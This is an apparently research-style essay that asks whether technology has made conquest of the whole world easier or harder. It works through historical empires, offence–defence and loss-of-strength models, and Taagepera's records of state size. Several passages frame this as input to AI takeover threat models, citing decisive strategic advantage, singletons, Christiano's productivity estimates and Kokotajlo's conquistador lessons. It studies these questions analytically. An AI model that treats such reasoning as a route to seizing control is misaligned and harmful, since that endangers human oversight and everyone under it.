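# Does Technology Make Conquest Easier or Harder? Takeover Difficulty from the Stone Age to the Present

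## The claim and the ways to measure it

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world. Many rulers have tried to conquer large parts of it, and their tools have improved from stone axes to iron swords to steamships and nuclear weapons. Historians and political scientists have long studied why empires grow and why they stop growing. More recently, people who think about long-term strategy, many of them worried about advanced artificial intelligence, have asked more generally whether takeover becomes easier or harder as technology improves. "Takeover" here means that one actor gains lasting control over all, or nearly all, of the world it can reach.

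One answer is that takeover became easier for a very long time. A Stone Age band on foot could not reach distant peoples, let alone govern them. Iron weapons, horses, writing and ocean-going ships loosened those limits, and by the end of the 1800s a handful of European states controlled territory on several continents. On the same view, takeover may then have become harder again, though this part of the claim is more tentative. The proposed curve of difficulty over time is therefore non-monotonic, with a turning point somewhere in or after the 1800s.

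A rival argument is that the late stages of a takeover are the hardest in every century. A conqueror who holds a twentieth of the known world is one threat among several. Once he holds half of it, he is the common enemy of every remaining polity (any self-governing unit, from a village to an empire). Each then has a reason to arm or ally against him, a response political scientists call balancing.

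These two positions could both be right. Let D(T, s) be the difficulty of a conqueror's next step, where T is the technology level of the period's most advanced societies and s is the share of the reachable world that the conqueror already holds. The curve from stone to iron to steam describes how D changes with T, and the argument about late stages describes how D changes with s. They conflict only if D rises so steeply as s approaches 1 that no level of technology lets a conqueror take the whole reachable world. In that case, better technology would affect only how much conquerors hold when they stall.

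### Where the parts come from

There seems to be no founding text that sets out the whole curve. Parts of it appear in separate online discussions, mostly in comments a few paragraphs long, which contain anecdotes and guesses but very little systematic data.

The half of the claim in which difficulty falls over time is clearest in a comment on *cultural accumulation*, a blog post about whether a person from 2020, sent back to around 1200, could gain more power than in their own time. The commenter thought that a traveller with the right skills might need 200 years to take over the whole world from a Stone Age start, but only 20 or so from a start in 1700, because with primitive transport it takes too long to get everywhere. Another commenter believed almost the reverse, that takeover gets easier the further back the traveller goes because the gap in knowledge is wider, at least until there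 is no established metallurgy to build on. In 1700, this commenter added, Louis XIV or someone like him would hear of the inventions and copy them.

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked why nobody had yet taken over the world. One answer was that controlling the world required the telegraph, and that rivals gang up on a leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, answered that technology steadily enlarges what a ruler can govern. His answer supports the falling half of the curve but doesn't explain a later rise. The telegraph could explain both halves, since it can carry orders to a distant governor and calls for help to a distant ally. But rulers may have needed the telegraph less than the first answer suggests. In the discussion of *cultural accumulation*, a commenter pointed out that European states held colonies around the globe when no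 message travelled faster than a sailing ship.

The rising half of the claim, that takeover has become harder, was debated earlier in a 2014 forum exchange. One participant argued that takeover attempts now meet concerted opposition because modern technology lets people coordinate, whereas ancient victims had no way to warn the next people in line. Another, who had just finished reading Herodotus, replied that the second half of the *Histories* is more or less a chronicle of such a warning and the response to it. The Greek cities of Ionia rebelled against their Persian-appointed rulers with help from Athens. Persia put down the revolt and moved on Greece, and the Greeks stopped two successive Persian kings.

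Herodotus refutes the strong version of the argument, that ancient peoples could not organise at all, but not a weaker one, that communications may have widened the circle of possible allies without creating the habit of alliance. The Greek alliance covered the lands around one sea, while the alliance against Germany and Japan in the 1940s covered several continents. But the earlier course of Japan's expansion is harder to square with the weaker version. Someone in the same exchange observed that Japan had been taking territory in Manchuria and China since 1931 and met little concerted opposition until it attacked American and British possessions ten years later. Outsiders knew about this from telegraph and radio the whole time, but most of them did not yet think the fight was theirs.

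People usually cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for the argument about late stages. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the version he kept hearing, which is that other projects will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that coalitions will act to cancel the leader's technological advantage. He disputes it by analogy with historical cases of technological leads. Christiano's own wording appears in a guest passage in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. Even in war, he expected coalitions to form and share technology until a handful of competing factions remained.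 His claim is about technology diffusion and alliances in the case of AI, which is narrower than a general law that the last stages of domination are the hardest.

Another explanation for why conquerors stall doesn't require a coalition. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which a conqueror starts small, wins, and uses the allies gained from each victory in the next battle. Siding with the strongest power in this way is bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing. A participant in the discussion asked why there has never been a world empire if each conquest makes the next one easier. The reply was that an empire gets harder to maintain as it grows, because messages travel further, languages multiply, and the ruling group loses cohesion when the outsiders are weak and far away. On a map, an empire that stopped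 for these reasons looks the same as one stopped by a coalition, so the absence of a world empire does not by itself support the argument about organised opposition.

### Five measures of difficulty

"Easier" can mean several things here, and much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different ones.

The simplest measure is the odds that one state conquers a neighbour. Conquest here means taking territory or a state by force, whether or not the victor keeps it. When both sides have similar equipment, the odds depend partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack rather than defend with the technology they have. Good figures are scarce. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk remembered reading that India had fallen to invaders in 19 attempts out of 21, "or something like that", but gave no source. Even a careful count would be somewhat misleading,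 because rulers tend to attack when they expect to win.

High odds of beating one neighbour are also weak evidence that takeover is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conqueror must beat ten rivals in a row and has an 80% chance against each. The chance of beating all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If each victory brings in allies and adds two percentage points to the chance of winning the next war, the chance of beating all ten rises to about 31%. If each victory instead frightens the remaining rivals into helping one another and subtracts five points, it falls to about 0.3%. The odds in the first war are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from whether winning makes the next war easier or harder. Kokotajlo and the people who cite Christiano disagree about which it does.

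A more direct measure is the share of the reachable world that the top power holds. Takeover means a share close to 100%. The share can be of land, people or output, and these three figures differ a lot for an empire that is mostly steppe or desert.

Holding means keeping control of conquered territory against revolt, secession and outside attack. People disagree about whether new territory pays for itself. One participant in the conquistador discussion started from a model in which a newly conquered region is a net cost, or close to it, for about a generation. Another answered that the benefits have almost always exceeded the costs, since otherwise no city would have had the wealth to keep more than a few small possessions. That reasoning seems sound as evidence that many conquests paid for themselves, but it does not show that the next one would have.

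Whether a conqueror holds a territory also depends on what counts as control. In the discussion of *cultural accumulation*, a commenter imagined a ruler who writes to a subordinate about improving morale and learns, months later, that the subordinate has put heads on poles at the city gate. The commenter suggested that the European empires could delegate over such distances because a governor came from the same schools as the people who sent him and shared their idea of the goal. Rome left a great deal to local rulers and still collected taxes. A defender of easy takeover replied that kings did often lose control of their governors, but that it was still "game over" for the conquered peoples. The commenter objected that this is an odd phrase for colonialism, given the situation today. Both have a point, depending on the time span. The colonial empires held for fifty years, but most did not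 last three hundred. A reasonable minimum for "lasting" control is that it survives the conqueror's death and the succession.

Another measure is the technological lead that a conqueror needs. The relevant term is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which Grace says he defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An actor can have such an advantage without using it. Using it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, adds that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on the opponents and the date, so a list of inventions can't define it.

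The last measure is the smallest force that can start a conquest. The usual example is Hernán Cortés. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* reports that he landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men. A commenter on *cultural accumulation* argued that going from one person to the whole world takes about eight tenfold increases, so a few hundred men are already a quarter of the way there. Another commenter thought the gap between being alone and having two dozen companions is larger than the gap between two dozen people and a million.

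The smaller the starting force, the larger the lead it needs. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader in Grace's group found this too strict, because the team might only need to overpower the armies and could ignore most of the economy. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Both assumed the team would work alone. In Kokotajlo's account, a small force recruits as it goes, so it needs a much smaller lead at the start.

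The Mongol Empire shows how much the answer can depend on the measure used. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires peaked at around 60 million people, to within a factor of two, while the Mongols reached about 110 million and then split in a war of succession within a generation. Takeover had never looked easier when measured by the population under one ruler, but it looked harder than it had been for smaller empires when measured by the ability to hold what was taken. The figures are one person's rough estimates, but the example would still hold if they were off by a good deal.

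Takeover, as defined above, requires a large share and a firm hold at the same time. An improvement in the odds against a neighbour, the required lead or the minimum starting force can contribute to a takeover but may not be enough to produce one.

### Technology level and technology gap

Most of the confusion in the debate comes from the 1800s, when the technology level was higher than ever before and the technology gap, meaning the difference in capability between two sides at the same date, was unusually wide. A few industrial states had steamships, railways and modern rifles, while many of the peoples they attacked had none of these. Colonial armies won repeatedly, but their wars alone cannot show whether a high level makes conquest easy or whether a wide gap does so at any level.

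The two commenters on the time traveller were in effect arguing about this. In their thought experiment, going back in time lowers the level of the surrounding world and widens the gap between the traveller and everyone else. One commenter focused on the level and thought the distant past would be harder, since slow transport makes the world slow to conquer. The other thought it would be easier because of the wider gap. They could disagree so clearly because the experiment separates the level from the gap, which rose together in the 1800s.

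Some historical cases do the same. Prussia and France had broadly similar technology in 1870, at a level far above that of any earlier century. The German states won decisively, but Germany annexed only Alsace and part of Lorraine, far less than Britain took in India. A single war proves little, but it is the right kind of evidence. We can see the effect of the technology level by comparing wars between near equals at different dates, and the effect of the gap between the two sides by comparing evenly matched wars with unequal ones fought at the same date.

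A gap is also harder to define than it sounds. *Cultural accumulation* argues that a modern person in 1200 would carry very little usable technology, because even a decent bicycle takes machines to make, and those machines take other machines to make. Technology counts in a war only if a side can build it, supply it and put it in soldiers' hands. The commenter who expected takeover to be feasible accepted much of this, but replied that the conqueror needs to be only slightly ahead of the local level, and only in the equipment of the best troops. If that is correct, small gaps matter a great deal while they last, which may not be long. Christiano's remark about diffusion and the example of Louis XIV copying the traveller's inventions both make this point. Level and gap are therefore not fully independent, since better communications and trade should help the side that is behind catch up.

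### Which world?

The estimate of 200 years from the Stone Age and 20 from 1700 assumes that the target is the entire globe. If the target is only the world the conqueror can reach, the comparison could come out differently, because a Stone Age conqueror can reach very little and so has little to take over.

China is the standard case. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its last rival in a state system, a set of polities in regular enough contact to fight and ally with one another. Qin had taken over that system, at least for the moment, because nobody was left to balance against it. On a world scale, this was a large regional conquest that did not touch Rome, Carthage or the kingdoms of India. The Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, so its takeover did not last even within the state system, although the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the territory.

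As transport improved, separate systems like this one merged. Sailors connected the Americas to Eurasia after 1492, and by the 1800s a strong state could send troops to almost any coast. Each improvement let conquerors reach farther, but it also added peoples to conquer and possible members of a coalition against them. An empire could therefore grow for centuries while its share of the reachable world shrank.

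People disagree about whether empires should be expected to grow as the population of their world grows. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk compared conquest to an epidemic. On this view, once an advantage passes some threshold, how far conquest spreads depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage, just as the richest people would be about a thousand times richer in an economy a thousand times bigger. The estimate that premodern empires had a ceiling near 60 million people suggests otherwise. If that ceiling is real, something other than a shortage of people to conquer was limiting these empires.

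## Models of why conquest could become easier, then harder

If something other than a shortage of people limited premodern empires, better technology may have loosened that limit, which would explain why takeover became easier. Explaining why it later became harder also requires an obstacle that grows with technology and eventually outgrows the benefit. Most of the models scholars have proposed include a loosening limit, but only a few also include a growing obstacle.

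### Surplus and escape

A conqueror who wants to rule people rather than drive them off has to live on what they produce beyond their own needs. Let y be output per person, m the minimum a person needs to live, and e what that person would lose by leaving. The conqueror can't take more than y − m per person for long without starving his subjects, or more than e without making them leave. He gains from ruling n people only if n times the smaller of y − m and e exceeds the cost of the garrison.

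By this reasoning, foraging bands are poor targets for conquest. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a band of 30 gathers a tenth more than they need. The whole surplus feeds three soldiers, and the band can walk away from them because its members own only what they can carry. A valley of 3,000 farmers with the same surplus per head feeds 300 soldiers, and the farmers can't take their fields with them. In this example, farming makes conquest worthwhile without making anyone more productive, because it concentrates people and keeps them in one place.

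The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that states arose where barriers stopped the losers of wars from moving away, a condition he called circumscription. On the coast of Peru, farming villages lay in narrow valleys with desert on either side, so a defeated village had to submit. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move deeper into the forest, and no comparable states formed. *Carneiro's Social Circumscription Theory* points out that he meant his theory as a general explanation, broader than people usually remember, in which hostile neighbours or a concentration of rich resources could also hold people in place. Carneiro later reformulated the theory in *The Circumscription Theory* (2012).

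Zinkina et al. (2016), in *Circumscription Theory*, doubt the Amazonian half of the comparison. Old World diseases and colonial wars had emptied much of the region before Carneiro did his fieldwork there, so a defeated group could easily find somewhere to go. The paper asks whether free land was as easy to find in the pre-industrial world in general. If land was usually full, most defeated people were trapped, and being trapped can't explain why states arose in some places but not others. *Early State Formation* rejects the theory outright. It holds that early states arose only where wild or renewable food was unusually abundant, and so explains them by surplus rather than by blocked escape. The mountain-ringed Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico is hard to reconcile with that view, because a state grew there out of war between rival societies without any great concentration of resources.

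Fog (2017), in *Different Kinds of War in Human History*, describes a loop through which surplus also compounds: better farming feeds more people, more people make a larger army, and the army conquers neighbours, who then adopt the better farming. But the largest population does not necessarily win, because conflict favours societies whose institutions generate a large free surplus and direct it towards state power, as Levine and Modica (2013) argue in *Anti-Malthus*.

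All of this assumes the conqueror wants subjects. Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, cite an argument by Bowles and Choi that farming was at first a worse way of getting food than foraging, and spread because farmers had the military means to push foragers off their land. If so, foragers were hard to rule but not hard to displace. Escape also gets harder as a conqueror's share of the world grows, because there are fewer places to run to. In this respect, the last stages of a takeover should be easier than the first.

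### Distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962 that a state is strongest at home and grows weaker the farther away it fights. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, describe his diagram, which reduces the world to a line with one country at each end. Each country's military power falls at a steady rate with distance from home, and that rate is the loss-of-strength gradient.

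Let A be the attacker's strength at home, D the defender's, and k the strength that the attacker loses per kilometre. The attacker can overpower a defender at home out to a distance

R = (A − D) / k.

In an example with invented numbers, the attacker starts with strength A = 100, the defender has strength D = 60, and the attacker loses 4 points per 100 km. His reach is 1,000 km. If better transport halves the loss to 2 points per 100 km, his reach doubles to 2,000 km, and the area within reach quadruples if he can march in every direction over open country. Halving the rate of loss would also double his reach if strength fell by a fixed percentage per kilometre instead.

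In this model, easier transport doesn't help an attacker who has no lead, because a higher technology level only multiplies an existing technology gap. When A equals D, the reach is zero whatever k is, and the frontier between two equal states stays at the midpoint.

In the gradient model, cheaper transport makes conquest easier as long as each defender fights alone. But it also brings allies closer. Suppose the defender has an ally of strength 60 who lives 1,500 km away. At the old transport cost, the ally has no strength left on arrival. At the new cost, it arrives with 30 points, which brings the defenders' combined strength to 90 and cuts the attacker's reach to 500 km, half of what it was before transport improved. This example assumes that the ally would come.

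Boulding himself later thought that distance was losing its importance. Those who disagree reply that although a great power may be able to strike anywhere, even a small loss of strength on the way can decide a war against an opponent that is nearly as strong. Researchers still find the loss-of-strength gradient useful, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that students of international relations generally overlook it when they debate whether equal or unequal power causes more disputes. Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, add economies of scale in producing violence. If a bigger army costs less per unit of force, each conquest can increase the conqueror's lead at home as well as his territory, and his reach grows faster than the simple formula implies.

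### Orders and relief

An empire also has to react when something goes wrong at its edge. If a province R kilometres away revolts, the news travels to the capital at speed u and the relief force travels back at speed v. The garrison has to hold out for

T = R/u + R/v.

If a garrison can hold out for a time H, news travels at speed u and troops travel at speed v, the centre can rescue provinces up to a distance R = H / (1/u + 1/v). The telegraph raises only u. For illustration, if a province is 3,000 km away, couriers ride 80 km a day and an army marches 20 km a day, relief arrives after about 188 days. A telegraph line cuts this to 150 days. A railway that moves troops at 300 km a day, with riders still carrying the news, cuts it to about 48. The telegraph helps an overseas empire more, because news and troops sail at the same speed and instant news halves the wait.

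This weakens the suggestion, from the LessWrong discussion of why nobody has taken over the world, that large-scale control was impossible before the telegraph. Rome governed from Britain to Syria for centuries with riders and ships. Rome was small compared with the globe, and at the courier's pace a message would take 250 days to reach the farthest point on Earth, 20,000 km away, and the reply would take another 250. But European states held colonies on the far side of the world in the age of sail, when a Spanish governor in Manila could wait more than a year for a reply from Madrid.

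Rome coped with delay partly by keeping legions near the frontier, so that relief didn't have to come from the capital. This reduced the danger from provincial rebels, but it also gave generals far from Rome armies of their own. Vespasian used his to become emperor in AD 69.

Fog has a different explanation for why large empires stall. An empire needs discipline to hold its many peoples together, and border wars supply it. Once the border is too distant, communication with the war zone becomes difficult and people at the centre lose interest in defending it. Fog draws on the historian Peter Turchin, who uses the Arabic word *asabiya* for the solidarity that develops along a hostile frontier and weakens farther away. Fog criticises Turchin for defining asabiya poorly, but Fog's own account has no measurements either. If Fog is right, the telegraph should have helped less than the formula implies,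 since people in the capital can read about a frontier war the next morning and still not care. Britain had a telegraph link to India by 1870 but still left in 1947, for many reasons that did not include slow messages.

### Attack and defence

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) traces the study of the balance between attack and defence to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He described the balance both as the effectiveness of money spent on attack compared with money spent on defence and as the advantage of moving first. He argued that when attack is easy, states have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike before a threat grows. Stephen Van Evera gave more reasons why easy conquest makes war more likely. One of his measures is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a state with comparable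 resources. Attack is almost never easier than defence in absolute terms, so writers who call a period "offence-dominant" usually mean only that conquest was easier than usual.

Supporters of this theory tell a history that looks more like a zigzag than a curve with one turning point. According to a Hoover Institution account, siege guns made most castles obsolete within a few decades in the 1400s. Engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a lower, longer, angled fortress that could absorb cannon fire. By conventional accounts, attackers did better with the weapons of the mid-1800s than with those of 1914, when machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

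The new fortresses complicate the link between easy attack and easy takeover. They helped defenders, but they needed larger garrisons and cost so much that only a few monarchs could afford them. A military technology can therefore favour defence in every battle and still reduce the number of independent states. Easy attack also makes conquests harder to keep, because the conqueror has to defend them against neighbours with the same weapons.

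Rivals also copy new weapons, as Christiano expected. *War and Technology*, an essay from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, adds that enemies do this even during a war, by copying weapons they capture. The essay also holds that the armies of 1918 would have easily defeated those of 1914, but both sides had changed together, so no 1918 army faced a 1914 one.

Critics doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful idea. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had used the term for several things, including the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons and the incentive to strike first, and that these don't always go together. In 2000, Keir Lieber compared the theory's predictions with what followed major innovations such as railways and tanks, and found the supposed balance a poor guide to who won or why states went to war.

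*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) responds to complaints that the balance has no agreed definition and cannot be measured. It defines the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on the forces already in place. This answers Levy better than it answers Lieber, because a clearly defined, measurable balance might still predict little. The debate continues, and Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, opens by asking whether a meaningful balance exists that substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are. Levy's objection is especially strong against definitions that count diplomatic and political factors as well as weapons. If the balance includes allies' willingness to help, then it is nearly circular to say that conquest was hard because defence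 had the advantage.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a U-shaped curve for the welfare of states, but this doesn't show how easy it is to conquer the world. In its model, two states arm and decide whether to attack. They fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy arms spending and the wars that do happen are large. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars are smaller, quicker and cheaper.

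### What happens when both sides grow

If a state needs $3 million of forces to beat an opponent who has spent $1 million, one common definition puts the offense-defense balance at 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition assumes $6 million would be just enough to beat an opponent who has spent $2 million, and that there is no reason to expect this. They ask how the attacker's prospects change when both sides' investments grow in proportion. They argue that in several cases, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

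Their model of an invasion starts from a defensive line with N points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which he will choose, so he spreads his force D evenly and has D/N at each point. The attacker, with a force A, concentrates as heavily as he can at a few points, but crowding sets a limit M on how many troops are useful at any one of them. To break through he needs B times the defender's local strength. At each point where he masses his full strength, the force that gets through is

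M − B × D/N,

or nothing if that number is negative. With Garfinkel and Dafoe's own illustrative values of 10 points, a required ratio of 2 to 1 and a crowding limit of one unit, we can work out what happens when equal armies grow. Armies of one unit each put 0.8 of a unit through the line. At two units each the breakthrough is 1.2, and at three it is still 1.2. At four it falls back to 0.8. With five units each, the defender has half a unit everywhere, the attacker would need more than a full unit at some point to get anyone through, and no point has room for it.

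A simpler example uses flaws in software. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, and attacker and defender each independently find a share p of them. The defender fixes every weakness he finds, which leaves the attacker with 100p(1 − p) that only he knows about. That number is 9 if each side finds a tenth of the weaknesses, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds nine-tenths, because the defender has then fixed 81 of the 90 that the attacker found.

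Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, he can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack succeeds if it succeeds somewhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time and every missile that gets past hits, then 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 200. The number of hits keeps growing because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to form a wall. Drones that can hover and coordinate might be able to form one, though the authors are far from certain. They expect scale to matter more as software and robots make it cheap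 to multiply both attacks and defences.

The rising part of their curve depends on counting the attacker's successes in absolute numbers. As both armies grow, the share of the attacking army that gets through the line falls from 80%, when each side has one unit, to 60%, 40%, 20% and then zero. In the software example, the share of the attacker's discoveries that the defender has missed drops from 90% to 50% to 10%. Absolute numbers are the right measure when the goal has a fixed size. Seizing a capital may take the same number of troops however large the war is, and one unknown flaw may be enough to break into a network. When success depends on proportions, more investment on both sides favours defence from the start.

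The model fits some of the fighting of the last century. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. If both sides had had twice the money, France might have closed the gap. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible beaches. They still took heavy losses, and Sword Beach was congested, so they were near the crowding limit. The First World War is closer to a test of the model, because the same weapons were used on fronts of different density. In the west, trenches ran from Switzerland to the sea and hardly moved for years. In the east, the line was much longer and more thinly held, and in 1915 Germany and Austria-Hungary drove the Russians out of Poland. Russia was also short of rifles and shells, so density doesn't fully explain the difference.

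The long-run version of this idea is that small early armies left most of a frontier undefended, while the mass armies of industrial states could cover it. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a suggestion by Johnson and MacKay that defence may be harder between hunter-gatherer groups than between countries, which would fit this account. They are cautious about ground war, though, because technology enlarges armies less directly than it multiplies discoveries of software flaws, and because it also changes the weapons. Their model also covers only a single round of fighting, without reinforcements, and an attacker who breaks through has not necessarily conquered the country.

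A country with four times the area has only about twice the frontier. If its army grows in proportion to its land, it can guard each kilometre of frontier twice as heavily. Dense defences could therefore protect both an existing empire and the neighbours it might try to conquer.

### Outsiders and fortifications

*Survival of the Weakest* is about which political arrangement a region spends most of its time in, rather than who wins a given battle. The model has two societies with the same technology and one unit of land each. Either each society keeps its own land, which is a balance of power, or one occupies both units. Levine and Modica call the second outcome hegemony, though occupying all the land is a stronger condition than outweighing everyone else.

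In the model, each society has a military elite and a commercial elite. Under extractive institutions, the military elite controls decisions and takes a large payment from the commercial elite, set at 1 per unit of land. Under inclusive institutions, the commercial elite controls decisions and pays less. If an extractive society conquers another, its military elite collects from both units of land, so it has a strong motive to attack. Serious wars are rare and start when one group happens to see an unusually large gain from fighting.

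Once a war starts, the chance that the aggressor succeeds is

b + c × (a − [(1 − f) × d + f]).

Here a is the aggressor's effort, d is the defender's effort, c is how much effort matters, and f, between 0 and 1, is the strength of fixed fortifications. When f is 1, the defense depends only on the fortifications, so extra effort by the defender makes no difference. Levine and Modica give the example of Masada, where about 1,000 people held out against Rome for years, and another 1,000 would probably not have helped much. When f is 0, the defense depends entirely on how hard the defenders fight.

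The remaining term, b, depends on outsiders, meaning powers that can interfere in the region but are hard to attack from within it. Strong outsiders raise the chance that a revolt against a hegemon succeeds and lower the chance that one state conquers the other in a balance of power. The standard example is England after 1400, protected from the continent by the Channel and a navy. When Napoleon marched on Moscow in 1812, for instance, Wellington moved against the French in Spain.

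If outsiders are weak, the region spends nearly all its time under one extractive hegemon, whatever the military technology. If they are strong enough, it spends nearly all its time in a balance of power. Extractive states last in that balance when fortifications are strong. When cannon can break the walls, inclusive states can last too, provided they take little from their commercial elites, who then fight hard because they have something to lose.

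In this model, cannon don't help conquerors unite a region, even though they make an attack between equal forces more likely to succeed. The outside strength needed to sustain a balance of power is no higher with weak walls than with strong ones. It can even be lower, because weak walls give people under occupation a better chance of throwing out a hegemon who has little reason to fight. Better siege weapons change the kind of state that survives more than the number of states.

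Levine and Modica compare this with 15 periods in the history of India, China and Europe, each a few centuries long. They judge outsiders to have been weak in four of the periods, all of which were hegemonies. In the other 11, when outsiders were strong, they find a balance of power in all but one, the hegemony in China under the Sui and Tang dynasties. Fourteen of the 15 periods fit, which is a good result, but Levine and Modica classified the outsiders themselves, and only as "strong" or "weak". Successive periods in the same region also aren't independent, so the 14 matches are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be.

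Their account of China depends heavily on one judgement, that most Mongols left Mongolia to settle in the lands they had conquered. Song China, which the authors class as inclusive, had effective siege weapons and strong neighbours. The Mongols conquered it, and on this account their emigration left China's outsiders weak. One extractive empire after another then ruled China until the 1800s. The authors found no demographic studies of Mongolia before modern times, so they infer the emigration from where the conquerors settled.

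They stop at the 1500s, when their model stops applying. Europeans became strong outsiders to everyone else, profited from empire, and had little reason to break up hegemonies abroad. In the 1800s they fought to preserve the hegemony in China. Evidently, outsiders' aims matter as well as their strength.

Extending the model to a world in which a conqueror can reach everyone counts against the claim that takeover has become harder. Outsiders have to be out of the conqueror's reach, and transport leaves fewer places that are. In a region with no outsiders, hegemony should last. Levine and Modica do not make this extension, and a model with two societies is a weak basis for it, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that a more connected world is safer.

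### Which models have a turning point?

Surplus, distance and delay can each explain, alone, only why conquest could become easier. In each case technology reduces an obstacle to conquest, and nothing in the formulas makes that obstacle grow again. The traditional offence–defence balance allows a turning point for each important weapon, but gives no reason to expect a single large one. In Levine and Modica's model, the change comes when outsiders gain or lose strength, which could happen at any technology level.

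Two mechanisms make conquest easier and then harder as technology improves. Cheaper transport first extends the conqueror's reach and then lets the defender's distant allies arrive in time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, growing forces first let the attacker exploit gaps in the defense and then let the defender fill them. The two mechanisms can be tested against each other, because Garfinkel and Dafoe's needs only two states, whereas cheaper transport makes conquest harder only if an ally comes to help.

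The most useful evidence would therefore come from recent wars in which the defender had about the same strength and technology as the attacker and no ally in reach. If defenders with enough troops to fill their frontiers usually held out, then troop density explains the change. If they fell about as often as similar states did in earlier centuries, and only states with foreign help survived, then allies explain it. Both could be true to some extent, and the sample would omit states that nobody attacked because they looked too strong.

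Records of state size can help test the two remaining models if they reach back well before 1800. If slow relief limited empires, the largest lasting ones should have grown soon after railways and telegraphs arrived, even where the conqueror's lead in weapons stayed the same. If outsiders matter most, hegemonies should form after the powers on a region's edge collapse, whatever weapons are in use.

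None of the formulas gives a date for when conquest starts to get harder. The peak in the invasion model depends on the length of the front, the crowding limit and the ratio needed to break through, and nobody has measured these for the world as a whole. The model is therefore consistent with a turning point in the 1800s, in 1500, or in the future.

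## The size of the largest states over five thousand years

A long record of state sizes is needed to test whether empires grew once telegraphs and railways helped relief forces arrive sooner. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) provides one that goes back to about 3000 BC. The political scientist Rein Taagepera built it mainly by measuring the areas of states on maps in historical atlases.

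His working definition of a polity is whatever gets its own colour in the atlas. He admits this is imperfect, but it limits his ability to adjust borders to suit his theory. He treats uncoloured land as belonging to very small polities, perhaps as small as a family. The method gives odd results where control is partial. The princely states of India count as British, but Poland and Hungary after 1945 don't count as Soviet, because they kept formal independence.

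### Three jumps in area

Taagepera finds no sign of a polity larger than 10,000 km² much before 3000 BC. The unification of Egypt then raised the area of the largest state to 250,000 km², and for the next 2,400 years the largest state usually held between 0.3% and 1% of the world's dry land.

The record jumped again around 600 BC. No state before 650 BC had held more than 1.1 million km², but Achaemenid Persia reached 5.5 million. Taagepera, following the historian William McNeill, attributes the jump to rulers learning to govern at a distance by giving provincial governors real power without letting them become independent. Persia used relay stations to speed up messages, and China later split each province's government among three officials who watched one another. The record then rose slowly for two thousand years, to 11 million km² under the Islamic Caliphate and 24 million under the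 Mongols, who held about 18% of all dry land.

Taagepera dates a third jump to somewhere between 1600 and 1800, but he isn't certain that it was distinct from the earlier growth. The British Empire peaked at about 35.5 million km² around 1920, a little over a quarter of the world's land and about 50% more than the Mongols held. The clearer change was that before 1600 the breakup of empires tended to leave many small states, while since 1800 the world has had a number of large and fairly stable ones. Six of the fifteen largest polities in history exist today.

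The growth of the largest empires doesn't match the arrival of the telegraph very well. Russia held 14 million km² by 1689, and Spain held nearly as much by 1780, when messages still travelled by rider and sailing ship. Britain grew from 8 million km² in 1800 to 23 million in 1850, about two-thirds of its eventual peak, twenty years before it had a telegraph link to India. Much of the new land was in Canada and Australia, where Britain claimed territory but had few officials, so the figures exaggerate how much it could govern by sail. France fits the prediction better, since its empire grew from 3.1 million km² in 1880 to 8.7 million in 1895, but by then French armies also had much better weapons than the African states they attacked. Message delay seems to have been a minor limit on how much land a state could claim, though it may have mattered more for how firmly the state could hold it.

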